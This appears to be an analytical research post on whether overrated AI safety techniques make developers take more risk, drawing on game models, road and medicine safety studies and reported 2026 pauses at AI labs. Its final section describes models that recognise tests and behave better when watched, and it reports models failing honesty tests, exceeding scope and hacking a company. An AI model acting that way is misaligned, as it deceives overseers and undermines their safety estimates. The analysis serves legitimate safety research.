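The last column of the table shows that a technique can weaken restraint well before it lowers the risk to 10%. At a risk of 15%, a developer should wait if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. At 12%, it has to be at least 81% sure. The technique might therefore start a race between developers who don't fully trust each other, even if they judge its effect on safety correctly.

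The table also shows where Tan and the post differ. If the rival builds, the gain from also building is 1 − q, which, as in Tan's model, does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the rival waits, the severity of the catastrophe counts in full. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which cooperation is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their players decide whether to start a race, while his are already in one and assume the rival will accelerate. Which model fits depends largely on whether developers can see each other hold back and believe that the restraint will last.

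The dividing line also depends on how much the players value winning. It equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from a catastrophe. If the value of winning equals the loss from a catastrophe, the line moves from 10% to 50%, and developers facing a 12% risk race whether they estimate it correctly or put it at 8%. One reader of the post suggested that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who thought this way might value winning very highly. According to the post, how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the line, though it does affect how much the developers need to trust each other.

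Fudenberg and Koh find similar cutoffs in a race over time. In their model, the hazard starts once the leader passes a safety threshold that advances at speed g, and firms can develop at any speed up to 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. In the simplest version, the hazard is constant above the threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between these two values, both racing and restraint are equilibria.

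In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level at the threshold get 0.40 per unit of initial profit if they keep pace with safety, but only 0.34 if they race. Racing is still an equilibrium, because a slight leader whose rival keeps racing gets 0.345 if it races too and 0.340 if it slows down. These firms know the hazard exactly and can still end up in the worse outcome, which supports the view that competition does the damage. Restraint is even harder to sustain if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

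But if both firms wrongly thought the hazard was 0.4, they would think they were in the range where lasting restraint can't hold, and they couldn't achieve the better outcome. This extends Fudenberg and Koh's result beyond what they prove.

The direction of the effect depends on what the firms get wrong. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint, mainly because firms give up less growth to keep pace with a threshold that moves faster. If the firms believe g is ¾ instead of ½, the dividing lines fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and restraint becomes possible even when they believe the hazard is 0.4. Optimism about the pace of safety research could therefore make firms more willing to slow down. But they would be keeping pace with their estimate of the threshold, and would drift further and further above the real one.

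## The view that oversold techniques still help because developers are not holding back

Overrating a safety technique does harm when it leads a developer to go further than it otherwise would. A developer that is already going as far as it can cannot respond this way, so any real improvement in safety lowers the risk, however much the developer overrates it. If AI companies are in that position, an oversold technique does little harm and is still worth having if it has any real benefit.

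### A limit on performance

Suppose there is a highest level of performance, L, that is feasible or worth paying for, whatever the danger. Computing power, money, know-how or customer demand could each set it. In the race where performance is free below that level, both developers then choose

x = Ŝ(1 − λ)/2, or L if that is lower

where λ is again the value of losing to a safe rival. Let x0 be their performance before a technique arrives, and let the technique raise true safety from S0 to S1. The worst that overrating it can do is to take both developers to L. The risk depends on the ratio of performance to true safety, so even then the technique lowers the risk if L/S1 is below x0/S0, or

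S1/S0 > L/x0

The right-hand side is the developers' headroom, the factor by which they would raise performance if they stopped worrying about danger. If developers are already at the performance limit, their headroom is 1, and any real gain in safety lowers the risk. If they start at half the limit, a technique is certain to help, whatever they believe about it, only if it more than doubles true safety. The same condition holds for any survival function in which more safety works like a change of scale.

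The table uses λ = 0.5 and a technique that raises true safety from 1 to 2. The developers judge safety correctly at first, choose a performance of 0.25 and run a 22.1% risk.

| Limit L | Headroom | Risk if judged correctly | Risk if overrated by a factor of two | Risk under total confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 18.1% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
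| 0.75 | 3 | 22.1% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 22.1% | 39.3% | 63.2% |

In the top row, the technique delivers its full benefit whether or not the developers overrate it. In the fourth row, it backfires if they overrate it, but the limit keeps the risk from going above 31.3%.

A price on performance also limits it, but less strictly. In the earlier race with a price of 0.1, total confidence raised developers' performance about sixfold, from 0.20 to 1.25. A technique would therefore have to make the technology more than six times as safe to be certain of helping. If a developer currently deploys nothing, no safety gain is large enough to guarantee this, because any deployment increases risk. The argument from performance limits therefore doesn't apply to the dangerous valley, where a technique leads a developer to deploy a system it would otherwise have withheld.

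Modeling Cooperation describes a similar result in the safety-performance tradeoff model. It says that safety improvements always reduce risk at the performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively costly. When companies start below the boundary, the first safety insights may not make anyone safer. Total safety rises only once alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary. Safety improvements may therefore be most useful when companies care little about safety, while small improvements could make somewhat careful companies more reckless.

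The same goes for developers that care about safety but have long underrated the danger. Suppose performance is limited to 0.5 and true safety is 1, but both developers believe it is 4. They would like a performance of 1 but have to stop at 0.5, where the risk is 39.3%. A technique then doubles true safety to 2. Even if they believe it has raised safety to 40, they stay at 0.5 and the risk falls to 22.1%. Their earlier overconfidence did a lot of harm, but it had already taken them to the limit, so the new overestimate adds no risk.

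### When the limit moves

A technique can also raise the limit. Modeling Cooperation mention in a footnote that their model ignores this possibility, which they expect to cause some risk compensation, though probably less than when companies operate far from the boundary. If a technique in the race doubles true safety and triples the limit from 0.25 to 0.75, developers who judge it correctly go up to 0.5 and the risk stays at 22.1%. If they overrate it by a factor of two, they go up to 0.75 and the risk rises to 31.3%.

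The limit will probably rise as computing power gets cheaper and research advances, so a mistake that is harmless today can become harmful later. Suppose the technique has doubled true safety to 2, the developers believe it is 4, and the limit is still 0.25. The risk is 11.8%, the same as it would be with correct beliefs. If the limit later rises to 1, developers with correct beliefs stop at 0.5 and run a 22.1% risk, the same as without the technique, while those who still believe that safety is 4 go on to 1 and run a 39.3% risk. Anyone who compared the risk just before and just after the technique arrived would have concluded that it helped.

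### A lone developer with bounded benefits

Trammell reaches a similar conclusion in *Notes on risk compensation* by assuming a limit on how much a lone developer can gain from performance. He considers unlimited gains unrealistic, partly because capability costs money. Even if nothing could go wrong, some finite level of performance would be best. The limit is on what technology can offer at a given time, not on how good life could be.

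As before, his developer chooses a performance of S − k, or zero if S is below k. Here k is the value of life without the technology. Once performance reaches the limit L, more safety no longer raises it. The table shows an example with k = 5 and L = 10, for a developer that knows the true S and one that always believes S is twice as high as it is.

| True safety S | Performance, correct beliefs | Risk | Performance, safety overrated by a factor of two | Risk |
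|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 63.2% |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 28.3% | 10 | 73.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 39.3% | 10 | 63.2% |
| 15 | 10 | 48.7% | 10 | 48.7% |
| 20 | 10 | 39.3% | 10 | 39.3% |
| 30 | 10 | 28.3% | 10 | 28.3% |

Safety work first raises and then lowers the risk from a developer with correct beliefs. The overconfident developer reaches the limit much sooner, so it benefits from safety work at levels where the accurate developer still responds by taking more risk. But the overconfident developer runs a higher risk than the accurate one until true safety reaches 15, and from there on the overestimate makes no difference.

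Trammell is suspicious of the sudden change at the limit. He would expect making planes 1% safer to make pilots a little more careless, though not 1% more. Near the most rewarding level of capability, a further increase adds danger but almost no benefit, so a developer that worries about safety at all should stop slightly short of that level. This always leaves some room for risk compensation, although it may be very small.

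He compares heroin with alcohol to show what happens far from the limit. Heroin currently kills fewer people than alcohol, presumably because its danger puts most people off. He thinks that if heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, it would eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people than alcohol does.

He guesses that risk compensation is usually only partial, mainly because users are often close to the limit. They also take time to respond to a safety improvement, and the risk is lower in the meantime. An oversold technique can therefore do some good before it does harm, which may matter a lot if developers use the time to discover their mistake.

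### Whether developers show meaningful restraint

One commenter on Trammell's post worried that casual readers would assume risk compensation was obviously a big problem for AI. The commenter argued that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people hold back from much of what they could achieve if they weren't worried about safety. The commenter didn't think this was happening and found it plausible that it never would, with the world going "full steam ahead until it gets death or glory". Without that restraint, in the commenter's view, safety work would simply make everyone safer.

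The commenter called it a realistic possibility that everyone would hold back and that earlier safety work would make them less worried. But such a world would be much safer if developers had similar views of the danger, because no outlier would then press ahead. Developers who agreed on how large the risks were would also be more likely to hold back in the first place. The commenter thought that a lot of technical safety work, not only testing models for dangerous abilities, helps people form this shared view. Much of what people call safety work could therefore be valuable even if developers responded to safer technology by taking more risk than before.

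This second argument is weaker for a technique that developers overrate, because they then share a mistaken view. In the earlier race with one optimist, the risk rose from 51.4% to 63.2% when the other developer shared the optimist's estimate.

When the decision is whether to deploy at all, agreement among developers can make a mistaken deployment less likely even if they moderately overestimate safety. In the earlier example, where deployment falls one standard deviation short of being worthwhile, five developers with separate, unbiased tests have a 58% chance of at least one mistaken deployment. Suppose that work on a safety technique leads them to pool their results and act on the average, but also makes each of them too optimistic by one standard deviation. The chance of a mistaken deployment is then 50%, and it exceeds 58% only if the shared bias is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations.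 If the five become equally optimistic without pooling their results, the chance is 97%, so the benefit comes entirely from the pooling.

Trammell replied that he had no firm view on how important risk compensation is for AI, and changed his introduction to say so. If he had to guess, he agreed that developers weren't holding back much, but thought there was a good chance this would change. Systems that promised utopia if all went well, but carried large risks, would give developers much more reason to stay far below the limit. More safety would then lead them to take more risk. If most safety work already helps people understand the danger, he saw the worry about risk compensation as a reason to keep it that way.

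### Restraint in 2026

Whether developers hold back is a separate question from how safe their systems are or how well they measure the danger. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats "capability restraint" as its own factor, alongside safety progress and risk evaluation. Events in 2026 provide a test of the commenter's premise that developers are not holding back.

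Some news reports support the claim that developers are not holding back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic rolled this back in February in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect this from a company that thinks its rivals won't wait.

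But later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, its most advanced model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. After its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI said its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks.

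During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations but kept its largest planned runs on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with its largest run, according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted this run on 28 August with new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

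Anthropic made a similar decision despite having dropped its pledge. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October after tightening its security and blocking internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In late September, it also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market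 debut, and said it had beaten Anthropic's most powerful model on a test of professional work (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

These decisions show that AI companies do not always go as fast as they can. Their judgement of safety at least sometimes affects what they train and release, so a technique that changes this judgement could also change their behaviour.

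### How much restraint the pauses imply

The delays were fairly short. Suppose the highest feasible performance doubles every year and a developer releases its systems two months later than it could. Its systems then perform at 89% of the limit, and a technique that makes them more than 12% safer would lower the risk even under total confidence. If the limit doubles every four months, the same delay leaves the developer at 71% of it, and the technique has to make its systems more than 41% safer. Neither gain is trivial, but a good technique might achieve it. Judged by delay alone, the commenter's argument still looks quite strong.

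Measuring restraint by delay misses much of it, though, because performance in the race also includes how boldly a developer uses its system. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A company that trusted its models more could lift such a restriction, perhaps far more quickly than it could build a more capable model. Companies could therefore have much more room to deploy their systems more boldly than to make them more capable.

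It is also unclear how much of this restraint came from fear of a catastrophe. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. These are safety problems, but they also make the product worse. A company that cared only about sales might hold back a model with the same faults, and a lower estimate of catastrophe risk might not change its decision.

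Companies' own rules determine how much an overestimate matters. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It says these requirements slow releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". If that confidence is justified, the reviews hold back dangerous models and let safer ones through. But if a review relies on misleading evidence, the company would approve a model it should have stopped.

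Anthropic's old pledge had the same weakness. If the company had overrated a new safeguard, it could have concluded that its models were under control and kept training when the pledge required a pause. Now that it has dropped the pledge, overrating a safeguard may change its behaviour less, because it is already holding back less. That doesn't make dropping the pledge safer overall. A company at the performance limit gets the full benefit of any real safety gain, but it accepts more danger to reach that limit.

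None of these events shows how strongly companies respond to estimated safety. Measuring that requires knowing how much a company's estimate changed and how much further it then went, but the companies' statements describe pauses and new safeguards without giving an estimate of catastrophe risk before and after. Security, monitoring and public scrutiny also changed at about the same time. A company that slows down after a frightening incident also won't necessarily speed up by as much after a reassuring test.

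OpenAI's restart in August shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether new safeguards have made training safer overall. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards halved the danger of any given training run. The company would have kept the full benefit if it resumed the run it had originally planned, but none of it if its new confidence led it to choose a run that would be twice as dangerous without the safeguards. In both cases, outsiders would have seen a pause, a list of new safeguards and a restart.

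## Does behaviour follow perceived safety? Evidence from cars and medicines

Nobody outside the AI companies can yet measure how far the companies' behaviour follows their estimates of danger. But economists have used decades of accident records to test whether drivers and parents take more risks when they feel safer. Most of this research concerns safety devices that worked. The closest precedent for a safety technique that people overrate comes from a study of child-resistant medicine bottles.

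### Car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several car safety features compulsory. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices, but they assumed that people would drive the safer cars exactly as they had driven the old ones.

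The economist Sam Peltzman challenged that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In his account, drivers choose a "driving intensity", and more speed or thrills cost them some safety. A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, turns this into a small model. Driving intensity equals the car's safety, F, times the accident risk that the driver accepts, r. In the simplest case, the driver's satisfaction is

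(1 − r) · F · r

which is highest at r = ½ whatever the value of F. If cars become twice as safe, the driver drives twice as intensively and runs the same risk, much as developers do in the race where performance is free. Drivers with other preferences might give back only part of the gain, so only data can settle how large the effect is.

Peltzman analysed trends in published death figures alongside economic and other variables, and concluded that drivers' responses had almost completely offset the benefit of the devices. The trends over time suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants at the expense of more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, although his cross-sectional data didn't show this. He was most confident that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He was more cautious about the cause, and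 the summary of his companion study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Later researchers mostly disagreed with Peltzman about the death rate. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 to estimate that about 37,000 more people would have died in those years without the federal standards. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's explanation predicts.

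Seat belt laws provide a cleaner test, because US states adopted them at different times. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belts make people drive less carefully, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested this with data from every state between 1983 and 1997. Belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them. Cohen and Einav also explain why some earlier studies had found compensation. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't change how anyone drives. Once they allowed for this, the apparent compensation was no longer significant.

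*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths. Most of the paper's estimates for people outside cars show no clear change in deaths, but a few show an increase, mainly those that give more weight to populous states. Drivers may therefore still compensate slightly for wearing belts by driving less carefully.

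Some kinds of evidence can't detect compensation. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that crash tests leave out drivers' reactions and police accident reports leave out everyone who avoided an accident. They think state-level data can give credible answers, but only to a narrow range of questions. They also cite their earlier finding, with Fred Mannering, that riskier driving seemed to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. The response may therefore differ between devices.

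Experimenters also observed driving behaviour directly in a Dutch study on real roads, described in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*. When people who habitually refused to wear seat belts put them on at the experimenter's request, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they had without belts. Habitual refusers may not be typical drivers, but the study shows that feeling protected can change how someone drives.

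All of these studies test whether people take more risks after a real gain in safety, and none of the people studied were competing for a prize. The studies don't establish whether drivers overrated the devices. Drivers had some reason to overrate seat belts, since the US government expected a rise in belt use from 68% to 90% to save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav's estimates imply 1,500 to 3,000. If drivers believed the official figure, that belief doesn't seem to have made them much more reckless.

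### Racing drivers

Stock car racing is closer to an AI race because drivers gain by taking risks that their rivals avoid. It also provides better data. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that researchers can observe the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars become safer.

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR stock car races in the United States. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), their data ran from 1972 to 1993, and a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Five drivers with long careers showed the same tendency, so changes in who was racing don't explain it. Total injuries still fell. If safety here means the chance of avoiding injury in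 an accident, and recklessness means the number of accidents, a 10% cut in injuries per accident would lower total injuries by about 8%, because the extra accidents would cancel roughly a fifth of the benefit.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied the introduction of a compulsory head-and-neck restraint in car racing. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but the number of accidents per race went up. The restraint made racing more dangerous for spectators and pit crews, who had no say in how the drivers drove.

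In Formula One, driver behaviour seems to have fully offset safety improvements for a time. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

These safety gains were real too, although some people in the sport thought drivers overrated them. Econlib reported that Geoff Smith, the president of a NASCAR team, complained of "undeserved complacency" after other drivers wrecked his team's cars. But NASCAR's top three series had gone five years with no deaths and few serious injuries, so the drivers may have judged their own danger quite accurately and cared less about wrecking cars.

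Compensation is easier to find in racing than in studies of seat belt laws. Trammell suggests in *Notes on risk compensation* that this is because racing drivers gain more from taking extra risk. Driving slightly faster can noticeably improve a racing driver's chance of winning, but it saves a commuter only a few minutes. This fits the theory that people near their performance limit compensate little. However, the racing data are also much cleaner, so the contrast doesn't prove that competition causes the difference.

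### The lulling effect

In 1972, the US Food and Drug Administration began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. The economist W. Kip Viscusi examined the results in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) and argued that the caps had lulled parents into taking less care.

Viscusi argues that parents who mistakenly think a cap is childproof see less need to keep the bottle out of reach. Many precautions also cover several products at once, which he calls an indivisibility. A parent who stops locking the medicine cabinet exposes a child to everything in it, including bottles without safety caps.

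A small illustrative calculation shows how the two work together. Suppose a family keeps aspirin and another painkiller in the same cabinet. The two are equally dangerous, and only the aspirin gets a new cap, which really removes 30% of its danger at any given level of care. The chance of poisoning from each bottle is inversely proportional to the parents' care, y, and care costs effort. The parents want to minimise

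D/y + y

where D is the total danger they think the two bottles pose, so they choose y = √D. The changes below are relative to the situation before the cap.

| What parents believe about the cap | Care | Aspirin poisonings | Poisonings from the other painkiller | All poisonings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | no change | −30% | no change | −15% |
| It removes 30% of the danger (correct) | −8% | −24% | +8% | −8% |
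| It is childproof | −29% | −1% | +41% | +20% |

The cap reduces poisonings if the parents judge its safety correctly, but increases them if the parents think it removes more than about 56% of the danger. If they think it is childproof, all of the increase comes from the bottle without the new cap.

Viscusi found a similar pattern. Aspirin poisonings among young children didn't fall below their previous trend after 1972. Poisonings from other painkillers (analgesics) rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Higher sales accounted for part of this, but 47% of the increase came from an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. He concluded that the rule had done more harm than good, causing 3,500 additional analgesic poisonings a year among children under five. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, which reprints this conclusion,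 wrongly describes these poisonings as deaths.

Viscusi reported similar patterns for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing products. He thought it possible but unlikely that fully rational parents would respond so strongly, and considered the lulling effect a better explanation. But he inferred what parents believed from the poisoning figures. Parents who judged the cap's safety accurately would take a little less care too, as the middle row of the table shows. Some parents also left the caps off because they were hard to open, which could explain the disappointing aspirin figures without any false belief. Leaving caps off wouldn't explain a rise in poisonings from products without such caps.

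Other evidence suggests that the caps saved lives. The CDC, the US public health agency, reported that deaths of children under five from aspirin and its substitutes fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978. Poison control centres recorded 65% fewer such poisonings after the packaging law. These are simple before-and-after comparisons. FEE, a group that promotes free markets, published an article objecting that child poisonings had been falling gradually since the 1950s.

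The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator in charge of the packaging rules, estimates in its safety alert *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* that the packaging saved about 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin and prescription medicines. The estimate takes account of the general decline in accidental child deaths and of changes in how much medicine people used. In a later study, CPSC researcher Gregory Rodgers credited the packaging with a 45% fall in annual child deaths from prescription drugs, or about 460 lives since 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996). The CPSC was judging its own programme, but its analysis is still more informative than the raw decline.

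Viscusi and the CPSC could both be right. He counted poisonings, and his estimate of extra harm concerns products outside the rule, whereas the CPSC counted deaths from products that the rule covered. A cap that only slows a child down might also prevent deaths without preventing many poisonings, because the child swallows fewer tablets before someone notices. However, in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi (1985) found no clear evidence that the CPSC's actions overall had made products safer, and thought any benefit was too small to estimate reliably.

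In *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) later tested beliefs directly by giving 200 people cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. People thought the new lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement.

The medicine caps are the best candidate for a safety device that backfired because people overrated it, but the case is unproven. The caps probably saved lives among children who got hold of the medicines they covered. The evidence that they harmed other children is an unexplained change in a trend, and nobody measured whether parents' beliefs caused it. The parents also weren't competing with each other, so even if Viscusi is right, the case shows only that false confidence can do harm without a race.

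### How far this carries over to AI developers

The size of the response matters most for the race model. Suppose developers judged safety correctly at first and responded like Sobel and Nesbit's drivers, so that performance rose by about a fifth of the percentage by which safety seemed to rise. A technique that doubled true safety would then backfire only if they thought it had multiplied safety by more than about 30. If they responded like the Formula One drivers, any overestimate would make it backfire. AI developers could fall anywhere in this range, and the racing evidence doesn't show where.

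Competition makes a large change in behaviour more likely if a small lead in performance is worth a lot, as it is in car racing. There are also far fewer AI developers than drivers or parents. A parent who badly misjudges the safety of a bottle cap hardly affects the national poisoning rate, but one AI company that badly misjudges the safety of a technique could change the risk for everyone. We therefore can't infer much from national averages about how dangerous a single company's mistake could be.

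In another respect, the evidence from cars makes compensation look more harmful than it would be for AI. Padded dashboards and head restraints protect the driver but not pedestrians or pit crews, so any extra recklessness leaves people outside the car worse off. An AI safety technique that makes a catastrophe less likely protects the public as well as the developer. The public is worse off only if the developer's extra risk-taking outweighs the technique's real benefit. The parallel with car racing is closer for safeguards that mainly protect the developer, such as those that prevent accidents inside the company but not misuse by its customers.

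The largest difference is in how people learn about the danger. About 40,000 people a year died on American roads during the period that Cohen and Einav studied, so drivers and regulators could check their beliefs against a long record. Building Speed reports that when Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, insurance claims fell by 40%, presumably because people expected the roads to be dangerous, but were back to normal after six weeks. Deaths had also returned to their old level within two years. This was a single episode with no comparison group, but it suggests that people who drive every day can quickly revise an exaggerated fear.

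People learn less about a risk from experience as accidents become rare. By late 2015, NASCAR's top three series had gone more than 14 years without a driver's death, and Building Speed counted only eight full-time drivers in the top series who had raced when such deaths still happened. AI developers have even less evidence, because they have never observed the catastrophe whose probability they are trying to estimate, only smaller failures that may not share its causes. An AI developer who overestimates safety might also have no chance to correct the mistake, whereas a parent who trusts a safety cap too much may find a child with an open bottle in time to call a doctor.

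## Are AI developers' estimates of safety too high?

AI developers have no long accident record to learn from, so they mostly have to rely on tests before release and their own interpretation of the results. In the race models, optimistic bias does much more harm than random error when developers choose only how hard to push, and pooling results can't correct an error that everyone shares. There are good reasons to expect developers to be too optimistic, and in 2026 two leading companies badly misjudged what their models would do. But nobody has measured whether developers overestimate safety on average.

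### What tests leave out

Serious failures are rare, so even a fair test will often miss them. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, and its developer tests it on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from real use. The developer has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures and estimating the rate as zero. Otherwise it sees at least one, and its estimate is at least ten times the true rate. These errors average to zero, so they count as noise, yet about nine in ten developers would be too optimistic. After seeing no failures in 1,000 tasks, a careful developer would conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000.

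Running more tests reduces random error in a safety estimate, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when the tests leave out the situations in which the model fails. Every repetition then gives the same favourable result, and developers who use the same tests will share the bias.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world. According to the report, current methods don't reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave. Its evidence includes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

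Unreliable tests can underestimate a model's safety as well as overestimate it. A test made up of unusually difficult situations can make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. But a test misses any failure it doesn't provoke, so gaps in coverage on their own make a model look safer than it is.

### How tests fall behind the danger

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how a developer can underestimate what its system can do. They place dangers on a single scale from mild to severe, where y is the most severe danger the system is capable of. Each test is designed to detect danger at a particular level. The developer's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects danger.

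Let r(u) be the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level z is then

exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from z up to y. The estimate stays below z only if every test between z and the true level misses the danger. If the sensitivity has the same value k at every level, the estimate falls short by about 1/k on average, once the danger is well above zero.

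In this model, errors can only make systems look safer than they are, because the model assumes that tests never give false alarms. Bova and colleagues made that assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and they note that real tests could err in the other direction. (They call the resulting bias positive, but they define bias as the average estimate minus the true danger, which makes it negative.) The model therefore shows how large an optimistic bias could become, but it isn't evidence that real estimates are optimistic.

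In one example, danger is scored from 0 to 10, rises by 1 each period, and becomes unacceptable at 5. A developer with sensitive tests discovers that its system has crossed this threshold half a period late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, it discovers this one and a half periods late, and has a just under 10% chance of never discovering it. If the sensitivity of both sets of tests collapses above level 6, the weaker set misses the crossing 40% of the time.

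A developer that knows how insensitive its tests are can correct for it. If k is 0.5, for example, the estimate is too low by 2 on average, so the developer can add 2 to every reading and be right on average. But if it thinks its tests are four times as sensitive as they are, it adds only 0.5, and its belief is still too low by 1.5 on average. The bias therefore comes from overrating the tests, and a poor test may do little harm if everyone knows it is poor.

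Differences between developers' test results also matter. If two developers separately run tests with k at 0.5 on equally dangerous systems, each falls short by 2 on average, but the more optimistic of the two falls short by an average of 3. If they compare results and both believe the more alarming one, the average shortfall drops to 1.

Bova and colleagues also simulate what happens when competition reduces the budget for new tests, with spending that starts high and then falls quickly. At first the estimates become more accurate, because early spending paid for tests of dangers that no system posed yet. Once systems outgrow those tests, the shortfall grows rapidly, just past the point where danger becomes unacceptable. By then, years of accurate estimates could have convinced people that they understood the danger well. These findings follow from an assumed spending path, and the researchers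 say it is difficult to work out the sensitivity of real tests from published results.

In a race, the level at which tests stop working may matter more than the average shortfall. A developer decides how capable to make its system by estimating how much danger a little more performance would add. If its tests detect nothing above level 6, a system at level 10 gets the same results as one at level 7. A developer that takes those results at face value would see that its system is dangerous, but would see no added danger in making it more capable. It would then behave much like the developers in the earlier race who believed that nothing could go wrong, limited only by cost or feasibility.

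### When the model or the developer influences the result

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some AI models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its developer will overestimate its safety.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of its tests, it misbehaves in 8% of its tests. If further training teaches it to recognise four fifths of them, its misbehaviour in tests falls to 2%. The developer would think the training had removed three quarters of the problem, when it had removed none. This kind of error can make a safety technique backfire, because the developer overrates the *improvement* in safety. Here there is no real improvement to offset even a small increase in performance.

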